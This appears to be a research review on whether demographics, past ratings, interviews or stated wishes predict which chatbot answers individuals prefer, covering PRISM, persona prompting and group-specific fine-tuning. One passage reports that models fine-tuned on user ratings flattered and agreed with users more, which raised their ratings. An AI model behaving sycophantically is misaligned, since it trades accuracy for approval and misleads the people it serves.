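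No published study appears to report how well religion on its own predicts which chatbot answer a person will prefer. HUMAINE's rankings don't adjust for religion, and Ali and colleagues don't list it among the attributes they collected. PRISM records religion, but the published analyses mostly use it to study what people ask about.

Research that mentions religion mainly examines models. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) compared seven reward models' scores for possible survey answers with the answers people had chosen. The scores matched the answers of some religious groups, and of people with more extreme political views, less closely than those of others. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) found that chatbots respond differently to someone considering converting from one religion to another than to someone considering the reverse. Neither study asked religious people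 which AI answers they preferred.

Existing ratings may also hide religious differences, because chatbots rarely bring up religion and so raters seldom have a religious answer to choose. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) scored models' answers to everyday ethical questions for religious relevance, and the average was 0.084 on a scale from 0 to 1. Models were more likely to mention religion when a secular answer seemed insufficient, as with questions about what happens after death.

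A better test would ask religious and non-religious people to choose between the same faith-based and secular answers, and would include ordinary requests alongside questions about death or marriage. It would record religious attendance as well as affiliation. It would also record political views, because regular churchgoers in the US differ politically from other people, and a preference that seems to reflect religion could instead reflect conservatism.

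## What predicts a person's preferences better than demographics

Adding religion and politics to a demographic profile makes it more specific, but two people with the same profile still get the same prediction. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) gives the example of two 67-year-old white women, one who eats 800 calories a day and one who eats 2,200. A language model given only their demographics cannot distinguish them. It also needs information about each woman as an individual, such as how she rated other answers or what she says she wants.

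### Past ratings and value profiles

Sorensen and colleagues compared several kinds of information about raters on the same data. Their method uses two language models, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes some of a person's past ratings and generates a value profile, which is a list of values or beliefs that could explain those ratings, such as "Tolerance for bluntness and disagreement". The decoder takes the profile and a new text and outputs a probability for each rating the person might choose.

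The researchers trained only the decoder, a small open model from Google. If they had also trained the encoder, it might have learned to write profiles that helped the decoder but made no sense to people. They also trained decoders that received the past ratings themselves, the person's attributes, or nothing about the person. They kept half of the raters for testing. For each of these raters, they used some ratings to describe the person and predicted the rest.

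The table shows the percentage of ratings that each decoder predicted correctly. The profiles come from the best encoder, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the last column uses the largest number of past ratings tested, which ranged from 8 to 32.

| Data set | What people judged | No information | Attributes | Value profile | Past ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | US survey questions | 52.0 | 61.0 | 60.3 | 62.3 |
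| Hate speech | Online comments | 70.5 | 70.7 | 74.8 | 76.3 |
| DICES | Chatbot safety | 71.8 | 71.6 | 75.7 | 77.0 |
| ValuePrism | Moral questions | 59.2 | – | 77.3 | 77.9 |
| Habermas | UK opinion questions | 24.8 | 25.3 | 25.8 | 27.9 |
| PRISM | Pairs of chatbot answers | 56.6 | 58.6 | 60.4 | 58.0 |

In the first four data sets, which are much larger than the other two, past ratings held the most usable information, and value profiles kept 71–94% of it. On hate speech and chatbot safety, past ratings raised accuracy by five or six points, while all the demographic attributes together changed it by 0.2 points at most.

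A profile loses some information, but people can read and correct it. They may need to, because many different values can explain the same ratings and the encoder may infer the wrong ones. The quality of the encoder also matters a lot. On DICES, profiles written by two smaller models led to worse predictions than no information at all. Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from 2024, so current models may well write better profiles.

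The 94% comes from ValuePrism, where Sorensen and colleagues treated each of about 4,500 values, rights and duties, rather than each person, as a separate rater. A person's judgements rarely follow from a single principle, so they should be harder to summarise.

The hate-speech ratings come from the collection in which Hu and Collier found their largest effect of attributes. Little of that effect seems to carry over to new people, although the decoder was trained on only about 430 raters.

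OpinionQA is the exception, with attributes doing slightly better than value profiles. Political affiliation may not be the only reason. OpinionQA also had about 10,000 raters, compared with 864 for hate speech and 160 for DICES, which gave the decoder a much better chance of learning what each attribute implies. But the detailed results support the political explanation, since political ideology alone raised accuracy from 52.0% to 59.2%. Religion alone raised it to 53.7%, and sex, education, income and race each gave 52.5% or less. A set of attributes that the paper labels "identity" reached only 53.3%. These other attributes improved accuracy little, even though the decoder had about 5,000 people to learn from.

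Adding demographic attributes to a profile can still improve predictions. On OpinionQA, a profile combined with attributes reached 62.4%, which is as good as using 32 of the person's own answers.

### Groups based on past ratings

Demographic groups may predict preferences poorly because they are the wrong way to group people. Sorensen and colleagues tested this by grouping raters according to how they rate. They had the decoder predict each training rater's ratings from each of 100 candidate value profiles. They then searched for the set of two, four or eight profiles that gave the best predictions when each rater was matched to the best-fitting profile in the set. They assigned each new person to the group whose profile best predicted some of that person's ratings, and tested the predictions on the person's other ratings.

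These groups beat the best demographic grouping in all three large data sets that had demographics. The table gives usable information in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits):

| Data set | Best demographic grouping | Usable information | Groups based on ratings | Usable information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | Political ideology | 0.091 | Four | 0.109 |
| Hate speech | Importance of religion | 0.010 | Four | 0.029 |
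| DICES | Country | 0.002 | Two | 0.064 |

This is a fairer test than HUMAINE's comparison with judgement styles, because it tests the groups on ratings that weren't used to form them. The groups still have an advantage over demographics, since a developer can't place someone in a group until that person has rated something.

On OpinionQA, the groups the method found largely matched political ideology, although it had no access to anyone's politics. One group consisted mostly of liberals and another almost entirely of conservatives. On DICES, the groups were mixed on every demographic attribute, so the main disagreements about chatbot safety had little to do with age, race, gender or country.

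However, the two DICES groups seem to differ mainly in strictness. One profile begins with a high tolerance for offensive language, and the other with a strong reaction to overt negativity. Past ratings would therefore lose some of the advantage they have over demographics in this data in a pairwise comparison, where strictness cancels out.

### Interviews and surveys

A developer could also ask people about themselves. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and views on society. They then gave a language model each person's full transcript and told it to answer questions as that person would. The questions included 177 from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, and a standard test of the "Big Five" personality traits.

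Participants answered everything twice, two weeks apart, and the researchers divided the model's score by each person's consistency. A result of 1 means the model's predictions matched people's answers as closely as their two sets of answers matched each other.

| What the model knew | Survey answers | Personality |
|---|---|---|
| Two-hour interview | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Age, gender, race and political ideology | 0.71 | 0.55 |
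| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The model given interviews predicted the survey answers with a raw accuracy of 69%, compared with about 58% for the model given demographics. People matched their own earlier answers 81% of the time.

The interviews clearly helped, but it's hard to tell how much the demographics did, because the main comparison doesn't include a model that was given no information about the person. Random guessing would be right 27% of the time, but that is too low a baseline, because many survey questions have a popular answer that a model could guess for everyone. The demographic description also included political ideology, which should help a good deal with a survey that asks about public policy.

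The paragraph that people wrote about themselves was no better than four attributes at predicting their attitudes, but much better at predicting their personality, presumably because people mention being shy more readily than their views on government spending. In games played for real money, which tested traits such as generosity and trust, the models' errors didn't differ significantly, whether they were given the four attributes, the paragraph or a two-hour conversation with the person.

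Knowing a lot about an individual seems to matter more than whether the information comes from interviews or surveys. In the revised abstract of *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, a model scores 83% when given interviews, 82% with surveys, 86% with both, and 74% with demographics. These results seem to overturn Park and colleagues' first conclusion that interviews were more informative than surveys, which they based on a score of only 0.76 for a model given people's other survey and game answers. The benefit of more information also levels off. In the original study, a model given a random fifth of the interview still scored 0.79.

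Personality might predict which chatbot answers people like. In *How Individual Traits and Language Styles Shape Preferences In Open-ended User-LLM Interaction*, Chevi, Inui and colleagues (2025) let people adjust the style of a model's answers with sliders until they liked the result. They report that extraverts preferred plainer and less friendly answers, among other patterns. The study had only ten participants, who supplied 162 usable choices. That is far too few people to separate the effect of extraversion from the extraverts' other characteristics, and Chevi and colleagues call the work preliminary.

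### What a group label is worth in ratings

One way to compare a group label with individual information is to find how many of a person's own ratings are needed to predict their preferences as well as the label does.

Suppose a developer wants to estimate one of a person's tastes, such as how much they like long answers. Let $T$ be the variance of this taste across people and $r$ the share of that variance that a demographic label explains. Each rating the person gives measures their taste with random error of variance $N$.

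A developer who knows only the label should guess the group's average. The variance that remains is the variance within groups, $(1-r)T$.

A developer who has $n$ ratings and no label should combine them with the average for the whole population, giving each source a weight equal to its precision, which is one divided by its variance. Precisions add up. The population average contributes $1/T$ and each rating contributes $1/N$, so the remaining variance is $1/(1/T + n/N)$. The label and the ratings are equally useful when

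$$(1-r)\,T = \frac{1}{\dfrac{1}{T} + \dfrac{n}{N}} \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad n = \frac{r}{1-r}\cdot\frac{N}{T}$$

If noise has four times the variance of taste ($N/T = 4$), a label that explains 10% of the variance in taste is as informative as 0.44 of a rating, so a developer would learn more by asking the person to rate one answer. A label that explains half of the variance in taste is as informative as four ratings.

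Because precisions add, the label is worth the same number of ratings however many the developer already has, but its practical benefit shrinks quickly as ratings accumulate. The label that explains 10% of the variance reduces the unexplained variance from 100% to 90% for a new user, but only from 16.7% to 16.4% for someone who has already given 20 ratings. This is consistent with Orlikowski and colleagues' finding that demographic layers added nothing to a model that had already learned from each rater's own judgements.

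The formula assumes that taste and noise follow normal distributions, that people vary equally within every group, that the developer knows each group's average exactly, and that tastes don't change. Its least realistic assumption is that every rating independently measures the one taste in question. Two chatbot answers usually differ in tone and accuracy as well as length, so a choice between them is weak evidence of how long a person likes answers to be. This makes $N$ larger and the label more valuable. A label may also help predict several tastes at once. If it explains 10% of the variance in each of ten unrelated tastes, and each rating measures only one of them, the label is worth 4.4 ratings in total.

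Sorensen and colleagues' results allow a rough check, because they measured usable information for different numbers of past ratings:

| Data set | What the decoder knew | Roughly equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | All 11 attributes | 8 to 16 past answers |
| OpinionQA | Political ideology alone | 4 to 8 past answers |
| OpinionQA | "Identity" attributes | Less than one past answer |
| Hate speech | All 18 attributes | Less than one past rating |
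| DICES | All 5 attributes | Less than one past rating |

A political label is therefore useful for political questions. On other questions, a single past rating gave the decoder more information than the person's whole demographic profile.

### Why chatbot preferences are harder to learn

None of those five rows concerns a choice between chatbot answers. Sorensen and colleagues tested such choices using PRISM, but the results are too noisy to rank the kinds of information. They had only about 8,000 choices, roughly six per person. Each was between a person's favourite answer and the runner-up, which may have been almost as good. The margins of error on accuracy are up to about two and a half points.

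Some results show how little these differences mean. The most predictive of the 20 "attributes" was apparently the order in which the survey displayed its questions about priorities, with an accuracy of 60.4%, compared with 58.6% for all the attributes together. The survey software chose that order at random, so it carries no information about a person's taste. The value profiles also seemed to hold more than twice as much usable information as the ratings from which the encoder wrote them. In the appendix, religion alone gave an accuracy of 55.8%, which is slightly below the figure for no information and just as uncertain.

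Chen and colleagues used all the ratings of opening answers from the same study, 29,347 in total from 1,396 people. They compared answers to the same request to see which features each person rated more highly. On average, an answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.6 points higher on the 100-point scale.

After correcting for multiple tests, Chen and colleagues found that people differed consistently across their conversations in how much they rewarded five of the 12 features, including length, refusals and the use of lists. They differed most on length. On a scale adjusted for how widely each person spreads their scores, the average weight on length was 0.23, and the stable part of that weight had a standard deviation of 0.17 across people. If these weights follow a normal distribution, about 9% of people generally prefer shorter answers.

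Identifying those people is much harder. Chen and colleagues split each person's conversations, about six in all, into two random halves and estimated the person's weights from each half. The average correlation between the two estimates was 0.02, so the weights from one half were almost useless for predicting the weights from the other.

This result doesn't rule out stable differences, because the method would have failed to recover them from so few conversations even if they were real. When the researchers simulated participants who had stable tastes of the estimated size and gave them the same number of conversations, the correlation for length was still only 0.04.

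A correlation of 0.04 from about three conversations implies that each person would need roughly 60 conversations before real differences between people made up half of the variance in the estimates. This applies to simple averages of the estimates, and a more efficient statistical method should need fewer. In the formula above, $N/T$ is therefore about 60 for conversations, compared with 4 for ratings. A label that explained 10% of the variance in people's taste for length would be as informative as nearly seven conversations, which is more than most participants had.

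Those seven conversations would explain only about 10% of the variance, so the label is less valuable than this comparison makes it sound. A developer with either source would still mostly be guessing. Even if demographics predict a preference poorly, a short personal history may do no better, so the weakness of group labels doesn't show that individuals are easy to predict.

The tests on held-out choices bear this out. Chen and colleagues started from a pooled model that put 65.8% of pairs in the right order and added different kinds of information about the person:

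| What changed | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Added written feedback from the person's other conversations | +0.13 |
| Added the person's past liking for particular models | +0.13 |
| Added the person's written wishes for an AI | +0.06 |
| Added the person's own feature weights | −0.02 |
| Added the person's ratings of what matters in an AI | −0.23 |
| Added demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
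| Switched to a better pooled model, with no personal information | +1.11 |

The better pooled model used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees and so can learn that a feature matters more in some circumstances than in others. With this much data per person, learning more about what people in general like improved predictions far more than learning about the individual. In Kirk and colleagues' PRISM-X experiment, fine-tuning models on individuals' ratings also produced only marginal gains over using pooled preferences.

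In an earlier version of the test, which used demographics without the questions about AI experience, accuracy fell by only 0.32 points and the confidence interval just included zero.

People's preferences may differ more than these small gains suggest. If the noise ceiling for these choices is around 70 or 80%, accuracy may still be able to rise by several points, and personal taste could account for some of that. For participants with at least five earlier conversations, past liking for particular models added 0.32 points, but the interval (−0.17 to 0.79) includes zero. Someone who has used a chatbot daily for a year has a much longer history than anyone in PRISM. PRISM's word limit also restricted differences in length, the feature on which people's tastes varied most.

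### What people say they want

Asking people what they want should be quicker than inferring it from their ratings of answers. Before seeing any answers, PRISM participants scored the importance of seven qualities from 0 to 100. But most of them gave similar scores. Helpfulness averaged 90, factuality 89 and good writing 87, and qualities that nearly everyone wants can't explain why two people choose different answers.

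The exception was how important people thought it was for an AI to reflect their own values. Those ratings averaged 54 and varied widely. People who rated this as more important rewarded longer responses less. Chen and colleagues hadn't expected this pattern, so it needs confirming in other data.

People who cared relatively more about a quality did give higher scores to models that other participants considered strong on it. For example, people who value factual answers seem to favour the models that others find factual. But using this relationship to predict held-out choices improved accuracy by only 0.02 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

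It's unlikely that people had simply changed their minds, since most participants in PRISM-X still agreed with their written wishes two years later. General words may not translate into features of a text. Chen and colleagues tried to measure factuality by counting numbers and names, and helpfulness by how closely an answer matched the request. Neither measure was closely related to how factual or helpful people found the answer. People did find longer answers more factual, but the survey had no question about length. Chen and colleagues also cite a study in which 60 readers each made 100 choices between pieces of creative writing. The readers' stated tastes were again of limited use in modelling their choices.

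More specific requests predicted preferences better. Chen and colleagues used keyword rules to find requests for shorter or longer answers in the comments participants wrote after each conversation. About 7% of people asked for a shorter answer at least once, and 24% for a longer one. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, while the relative importance they gave to their general priorities did not predict this weight.

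The effect is real but modest. For someone whose comments favoured brevity by one standard deviation more than average, extra length added about 4.8 points instead of 5.6. This person would still be expected to prefer the longer answer, which explains why the comments raised accuracy by only 0.13 points. By the same estimate, only someone who asked for shorter answers in nearly all their other conversations would be expected to prefer them.

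The comments may contain more information than this test extracted. The keyword rules found only about a fifth of the requests about length that a human reader found, and missed indirect ones such as requests for more examples. A language model reading the same comments should catch many of these. Chen and colleagues also suggest asking people directly about concrete properties such as length, and testing whether their replies predict held-out choices.

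## What happens when a model is customised by group

Customisation requires both predicting what a person prefers and changing the model's answers to suit them. The model can fail at the second step even when the developer has picked a sensible attribute. For example, it might exaggerate a real difference between groups or write worse answers.

The easiest method is persona prompting, in which the developer adds a description of a person to the model's prompt. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) describes a common form, a short text telling the model to respond from the perspective of a demographic group. A developer can also describe the user and let the model infer what such a person would like. Neither version requires data on the group's preferences, because the model relies on associations it learned in training. If those associations are stereotypes, the answers will probably reflect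 them.

A more expensive method is to fine-tune, or further train, a copy of the model on one group's feedback. A developer might use ratings from women only, so that the model learns what those women actually preferred. But the model then treats every woman alike, and each added attribute requires more models and leaves less data to train each one.

### The PRISM-X experiment

In September 2025, Kirk and colleagues tested customised models on the people they were customised for. They brought back 530 PRISM participants, born in 52 countries, nearly two years after those participants had rated chatbot answers for the original dataset. Each participant compared four models without knowing which was which:

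- The base model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta.
- The pooled model was the same model, fine-tuned on the ratings of all PRISM participants together.
- The individual model was fine-tuned on the same ratings but also learned a code for each participant.
- The prompted model had the participant's demographics in its instructions. For some participants, it also had a summary of their stated wishes and past ratings, written by GPT-4o.

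The individual model reads a participant's code before the prompt. The code for person $i$ is

$$e_i = V w_i$$

where $V$ is a set of components shared by everyone and $w_i$ is that person's own mix of them. The model can learn from everybody's ratings what each component does, so it needs a person's own ratings mainly to find the right mix.

Participants held conversations about a subject of their choice, their values, something controversial and their emotional wellbeing. In each one, they typed an opening message, saw answers from all four models and picked their favourite. They then talked to all four for at least two minutes and rated each conversation from 0 to 100.

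| Model | Share of opening choices | Rating compared with the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Base | 22.0% | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 |

The individual model's mean rating was 65, so the base model's must have been about 59. Answers also averaged 59 when the prompt included a summary of the person's preferences, so on these figures the summary made no difference. With a demographic description in the prompt, answers averaged 52, about seven points lower than when the model had no information about the person.

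The gap between the two kinds of prompt is uncertain because the 59 and the 52 come from different participants, each of whom saw only one kind. When participants had to choose between models, which removes the effect of generous scoring, the demographic prompt did no worse than the summary, with odds of being chosen 1.07 times as high (95% interval 0.84 to 1.36). The choices confirm that the prompted models as a whole did worse than the base model.

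Shorter answers account for much of the prompted models' disadvantage. Their opening answers averaged 262 characters, against 306 for the base model and 355 for the fine-tuned models. Each extra 100 characters multiplied an answer's odds of being chosen by 1.57. An answer 44 characters shorter than the base model's should therefore have $1.57^{-0.44} \approx 0.82$ times the odds, and the actual figure was 0.80. After Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the prompted models' disadvantage in choices and rankings was no longer statistically significant.

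The experiment therefore shows that these prompts brought no benefit large enough to make up for the shorter answers. It doesn't show that people dislike answers adapted to their demographics. The researchers also used small open models (8 or 70 billion parameters) and did not optimise the prompts. They expect prompting to work better in the strongest models. A control prompt describing a random stranger would show whether it mattered that the details were true of the user.

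Individual fine-tuning beat pooled fine-tuning by only 1.46 points, so pooled fine-tuning achieved three quarters of the same gain over the base model without any information about who the user was. In the final rankings, the individual model placed above the pooled one about 51% of the time (interval 49% to 53%). Kirk and colleagues had reason to expect the pooled model to do worse, because it learned from people with contradictory preferences. They suggest that learning shared preferences benefits most users, and that the pooled model can also infer what people tend to want from the kinds of questions they ask.

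Higher ratings don't necessarily mean better answers. Both fine-tuned models flattered and agreed with users more than the other models did, and acted more like a friend. Participants gave higher ratings for both tendencies. A model trained on one group's ratings could develop the same tendencies, which would please the group in a short test without showing that its members have distinctive tastes.

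After the two-year gap, most participants stood by their written instructions for an ideal AI, although 47% made at least some edits when invited to. People's general wishes therefore last long enough to be worth recording. Over the same period, the share who used language models daily rose from 5% to 32%. People also want customisation, and a wish for personalised guidance was the only theme that became significantly more common in the instructions, rising from 42% to 50% of participants.

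### How models exaggerate groups

Researchers can test what a model assumes about a group by having it answer survey questions as a member of that group and comparing its answers with real ones. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trace this research in *Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents*. Early studies found that models could reproduce broad patterns of opinion. A later study found that simulated answers could have a realistic distribution and still lead researchers to different conclusions than real answers would.

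Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), who also reanalysed PRISM, ran one of the broader tests in *When Synthetic Users Fail*. They gave four models the demographic profiles of real people and had the models predict those people's answers to 10 questions from the US General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. The American profiles also included political views and party.

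One question was whether it is better for everyone if the man achieves outside the home and the woman takes care of the family. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in real Americans' answers, but 60–69% of the variation in simulated Americans' answers. The exaggeration was greater for confidence in banks, where political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real answers and as much as 67% in simulated ones. Among real Americans, the share with a great deal of confidence in banks ranged only from 13% to 24% across seven political groups.

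Models may exaggerate differences between groups partly because they tend to give the most likely answer. Suppose 55% of liberals and 45% of conservatives agree with a statement. A model that always picks the most likely answer will have every liberal agree and every conservative disagree. Political views then explain all the variation in the simulated answers, but only 1% of the variation in real people's answers. This can't be the whole explanation, because the models also exaggerated the differences when they had to give a probability for each answer.

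These two questions are among the worst cases. The median excess for each model and prompt was between 3 and 14 percentage points of variance, excluding one model that mostly failed to produce valid output on the values survey. Some of that excess is probably due to chance, because Chen and colleagues simulated only about 100 people per question, while the human figures come from the full surveys. With 100 people, seven political groups would appear to explain about 6% of the variance even if they had no effect. Chance on that scale can't explain a gap between 10% and 60%, but it could account for a good part of the typical excess.

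Claude Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated group differences more than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and neither predicted individual Americans' answers better than a table of what people with the same demographics usually answer. The table and the best language model were both right 58.9% of the time, and a logistic regression was right 62.2% of the time. On the values survey, the table scored 38.8% and the models scored between 17% and 28%. But the table used real answers to the same questions, which a developer would not have for a new question.

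Exaggeration can make customisation worse than ignoring the group altogether. Let $B$ be the variance of a taste between groups and $W$ the variance within them. If a model shifts its answers $k$ times as far as the group's real average justifies, the expected squared error for a member is

$$(1-k)^2 B + W$$

When $k$ is 0, the model ignores the group. When it is 1, the adjustment is exactly right. At $k = 2$ the model overshoots by as much as it would have fallen short by doing nothing, so the benefit is gone. If the group explains 4% of the variance, the errors are as follows:

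| Size of the adjustment ($k$) | Expected error |
|---|---|
| 0 (ignores the group) | 100 |
| 1 (exactly right) | 96 |
| 2 | 100 |
| 3 | 112 |
| 4 | 132 |

A perfect adjustment gains four points, while one that is four times too large loses 32. Chen and colleagues measured the gap between the highest and lowest group on each question, and the median gap in Sonnet's single answers was 2.3 times the real one in the American data and 2.5 times in the values survey. The small samples would have widened these gaps too, so Sonnet may exaggerate the gap on a typical question by less than a factor of two. It's also uncertain whether a model that exaggerates opinions exaggerates tastes in chatbot answers as much, but the room for error is small.

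Models can also get the direction wrong. Sonnet had the wrong group scoring highest on half the American comparisons and 72% of those in the values survey. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) reports similar errors with simulated Korean citizens. Within demographic groups, the simulated share choosing an answer was off by an average of 29 percentage points. On the one question that divided the personas, the model ordered pairs of groups correctly in only 10 of 22 comparisons, about the rate expected by chance.

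Other researchers worry about the opposite problem, that models make groups too similar. Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, checked whether the groups that disagree most in reality also disagree most in simulation. The relationship was weak or negative for political opinions, moral dilemmas and the appeal of websites. Both findings can be true, because a model may exaggerate a difference when it has a stereotype to draw on and otherwise miss it. For example, it could place liberals and conservatives much too far apart on banks but miss a real difference over website design.

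Adding detail to a persona doesn't reliably improve predictions. In a marketing test by Bhattacharyya and colleagues, models predicted people's behaviour correctly 61.8% of the time from age and gender alone. With detailed customer profiles, accuracy was 52.7% when the profiles were generated automatically and 50.7% when experts wrote them. The models' internal representations of different personas also grew more alike as the descriptions got longer. But those profiles described typical customers. Detail about the actual person should help more, as Park and colleagues' interviews suggested.

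Kirk and colleagues tried something closer to that by having GPT-4o play each PRISM-X participant, using the participant's demographics, written wishes and description of their own values. Across all participants, the simulated rankings of the four models had a correlation of 0.99 with the human ones. But for a single conversation, GPT-4o picked the participant's favourite model only 40% of the time, even after reading the participant's own conversations. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, and participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time.

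### When persona attributes help

Some studies report clear gains from persona prompting, although the results so far make it look useless. In *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) examined when the method succeeds or fails. They took 20 questions from each of four surveys in the US and Germany. Half were the questions that divided people most, and half were those they agreed on most. Six open models then predicted people's answers from five facts about each person.

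When the researchers compared the predicted and actual distributions of answers, the models were more accurate without personas on questions where people agreed, and more accurate with personas on contested questions. This makes sense because a model's default answer tends to match the majority view. When nearly everyone holds that view, a description of the person adds little and may make the prediction worse. When people are divided, one default answer can't represent them all, so the model needs some information about who is answering.

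Fröhling and colleagues selected five facts for each question, either by finding which ones best predicted real answers in the survey data or by having a language model choose. Facts chosen from the data gave better results. The language models were also inconsistent, and even the most consistent one picked the same fact as most important in only 58% of its runs on average. A developer therefore can't safely rely on a model to decide whether age or religion matters for a question.

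One earlier study that Fröhling and colleagues review found that adding irrelevant details, such as names and favourite colours, lowered model performance by up to 30 percentage points on tasks with objectively correct answers. Listing everything known about a user's background in a prompt therefore risks making the model perform worse, even when all of it is true.

The group label is often wrong because the developer has guessed it. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) found that personas built from people's behaviour in another setting rarely beat a description with a single attribute. Wrong guesses about demographics were a main reason, and results improved substantially when the true demographics were available. Wrong guesses also shrink the measured difference between groups. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 55% of one and 45% of the other prefer answer X. If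 a developer guesses each user's group correctly 80% of the time, 53% of the users assigned to the first group and 47% of those assigned to the second will prefer X. The guessed label then explains about 0.4% of the variance in preference, instead of the 1% explained by the true label.

Persona attributes are most likely to help when people disagree about the question, real data link the chosen attributes to the answers, and the attributes are correct. This evidence is limited as a guide to customisation, partly because the facts in Fröhling and colleagues' study could include a person's opinions and habits as well as demographics. The researchers also scored the distribution of answers across the whole population, which a model can get right while attributing the answers to the wrong people. In studies where models rated texts, personas worked better when human raters agreed, the reverse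 of the pattern in surveys. Nobody has yet run the same test on preferences between chatbot answers.

### Training on one group's feedback

Training on real feedback avoids relying on a model's stereotypes. Ali and colleagues tested this approach with ratings that their American and German participants gave to answers to prompts about gender. They fine-tuned separate models on ratings from liberals and conservatives, from white and Black participants, and from women and men, with equal numbers of ratings on each side. They repeated this with seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini scored the fine-tuned models' answers, and its scores agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time.

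The choice of group changed the models' behaviour by a small but statistically significant amount. The researchers also varied technical choices in the training, which makes it possible to compare the sizes:

| What differed in the training | Quality measured | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal or conservative raters | Emotional awareness | 0.049 |
| White or Black raters | Emotional awareness | 0.046 |
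| Female or male raters | Toxicity | 0.035 |
| Five-point or two-point rating scale | Toxicity | 0.044 |
| Keeping all ratings or only the majority's | Toxicity | 0.084 |
| Training method (DPO or GRPO) | Toxicity | 0.139 |

Models trained on liberal and on white raters' feedback scored higher on emotional awareness, and models trained on women's feedback were less toxic than those trained on men's. Choosing women instead of men as raters had about as much effect as using a five-point rating scale instead of a two-point one, and much less than the choice between direct preference optimisation (DPO) and GRPO, a training method that scores several answers to the same prompt against one another. Fine-tuning on all raters' toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the gap between the models trained on women's and men's feedback.

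The effects were also narrow. Training on women's toxicity ratings instead of men's did not significantly affect the model's emotional awareness, and training on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness did not significantly affect its toxicity. A developer therefore couldn't count on a group's feedback about one trait to make a model reflect that group's views on others.

Some of the difference may reflect how strictly each group rates answers rather than which answers it prefers. Conservatives had rated the same answers as more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants had rated them as more emotionally aware than white participants did. If a group already finds most answers satisfactory, training on its ratings should change the model less, even if the group ranks the answers in the same order as everyone else.

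The bigger gap in the evidence is that Ali and colleagues measured how the models behaved but didn't report whether liberals, for example, preferred the model trained on liberal feedback. Many liberals might not, given how little members of the same group agreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement about toxicity was 0.35 among white participants and 0.44 among Black participants, and it was similar within political groups, among women and among men. A model trained on one group's ratings therefore learns a compromise between people who disagree, as does a model trained on everyone's ratings. PRISM-X tested customised models on the people they were customised for, but it didn't include a model trained on a single demographic group. An experiment that combined the two designs would directly test whether people prefer a model customised for their group.

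### Modelling the variation inside a group

Some of these problems arise because a persona represents each group with a single perspective. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead have a model generate several perspectives for each group. Given a survey question and a country, a language model picks relevant attributes, such as religion or education, to add to age and gender, which are always included. The method then forms groups from every combination of these attributes and discards those that seem implausible.

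For each remaining group, the model writes several different viewpoints that its members might hold, and predicts how likely someone with each viewpoint is to choose each answer. If $P_{ij}(o)$ is the predicted probability of answer $o$ from viewpoint $j$ in group $i$, and the group has $m_i$ viewpoints, the prediction for the group is their average:

$$D_i(o) = \frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{j=1}^{m_i} P_{ij}(o)$$

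A second average across groups gives the prediction for the country. No step needs real answers to the question.

Wu and colleagues tested this method on 2,088 questions about politics and values, with data from 131 countries. Its predicted distributions were 8% to 26% closer to the real ones than those of an earlier method, which used one model for each broad community. The size of the improvement depended on the language model and the questions.

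They also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. On the full set of questions, predictions worsened most when each group was allowed only one viewpoint. For one of the models, they could also compare predictions with the real answers of people in each small group. Using several viewpoints instead of one cut the error within groups by 30%, so the gain did not come only from errors cancelling out across a country. Removing the demographics while keeping a variety of viewpoints usually made predictions worse too. Demographics therefore helped, but on the full set of questions they helped less than the variation within groups.

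The generated variation is still a guess. The method has no data on how common each viewpoint is, so it counts them all equally, and a fringe opinion can weigh as much as a popular one. Giving every group equal weight also worked slightly better than weighting groups by size, because predictions for larger groups tended to be less accurate. Equal weighting is useful for reducing error but hard to defend as a principle of representation. Wu and colleagues also warn that discarding implausible groups can exclude valid minority combinations, so this step may remove real people.

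The method predicts the answers of populations, not individuals, and the researchers state that it isn't meant to infer any identifiable person's beliefs. A developer could still use it to decide when not to customise. If the predicted answers within a group are split, the model could offer more than one view or ask the user a question.

### Arguments for and against using groups

Much of the case for using demographic groups is about representation rather than predicting what an individual wants. Developers need to know whose feedback trained a model that everyone will use, since models chosen only by men tended to suit the US population less well in PRISM. Ali and colleagues recommend regular audits of which groups dominate the data and whether technical decisions suppress minority views. Developers can sample representatively and still train a single pooled model, and the success of pooled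 fine-tuning in PRISM-X suggests that a diverse sample needn't make the model worse for the individual people sampled.

Group labels also help a developer find people whom the model serves badly. Suppose a group makes up a tenth of all users, and 50% of its members are satisfied, compared with 80% of everyone else. Overall satisfaction is 77%, so the developer could easily miss the problem without a breakdown by group. The breakdown reveals it even if group membership explains very little of the variation between users. Fixing the problem may not require customisation. If the model misunderstands the group's dialect, for example, the developer should correct that for everyone.

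A group label can also supply a first guess for new users, but the guess should be cautious. The label is often less informative than a single rating from the user, and exaggerating group differences can cancel its small benefit. A developer who uses it should shift the default slightly, base the shift on real preference data, and let the user's own choices override it quickly. The developer can also ask whether the user wants short or long answers, which takes a few seconds and avoids assumptions based on age.

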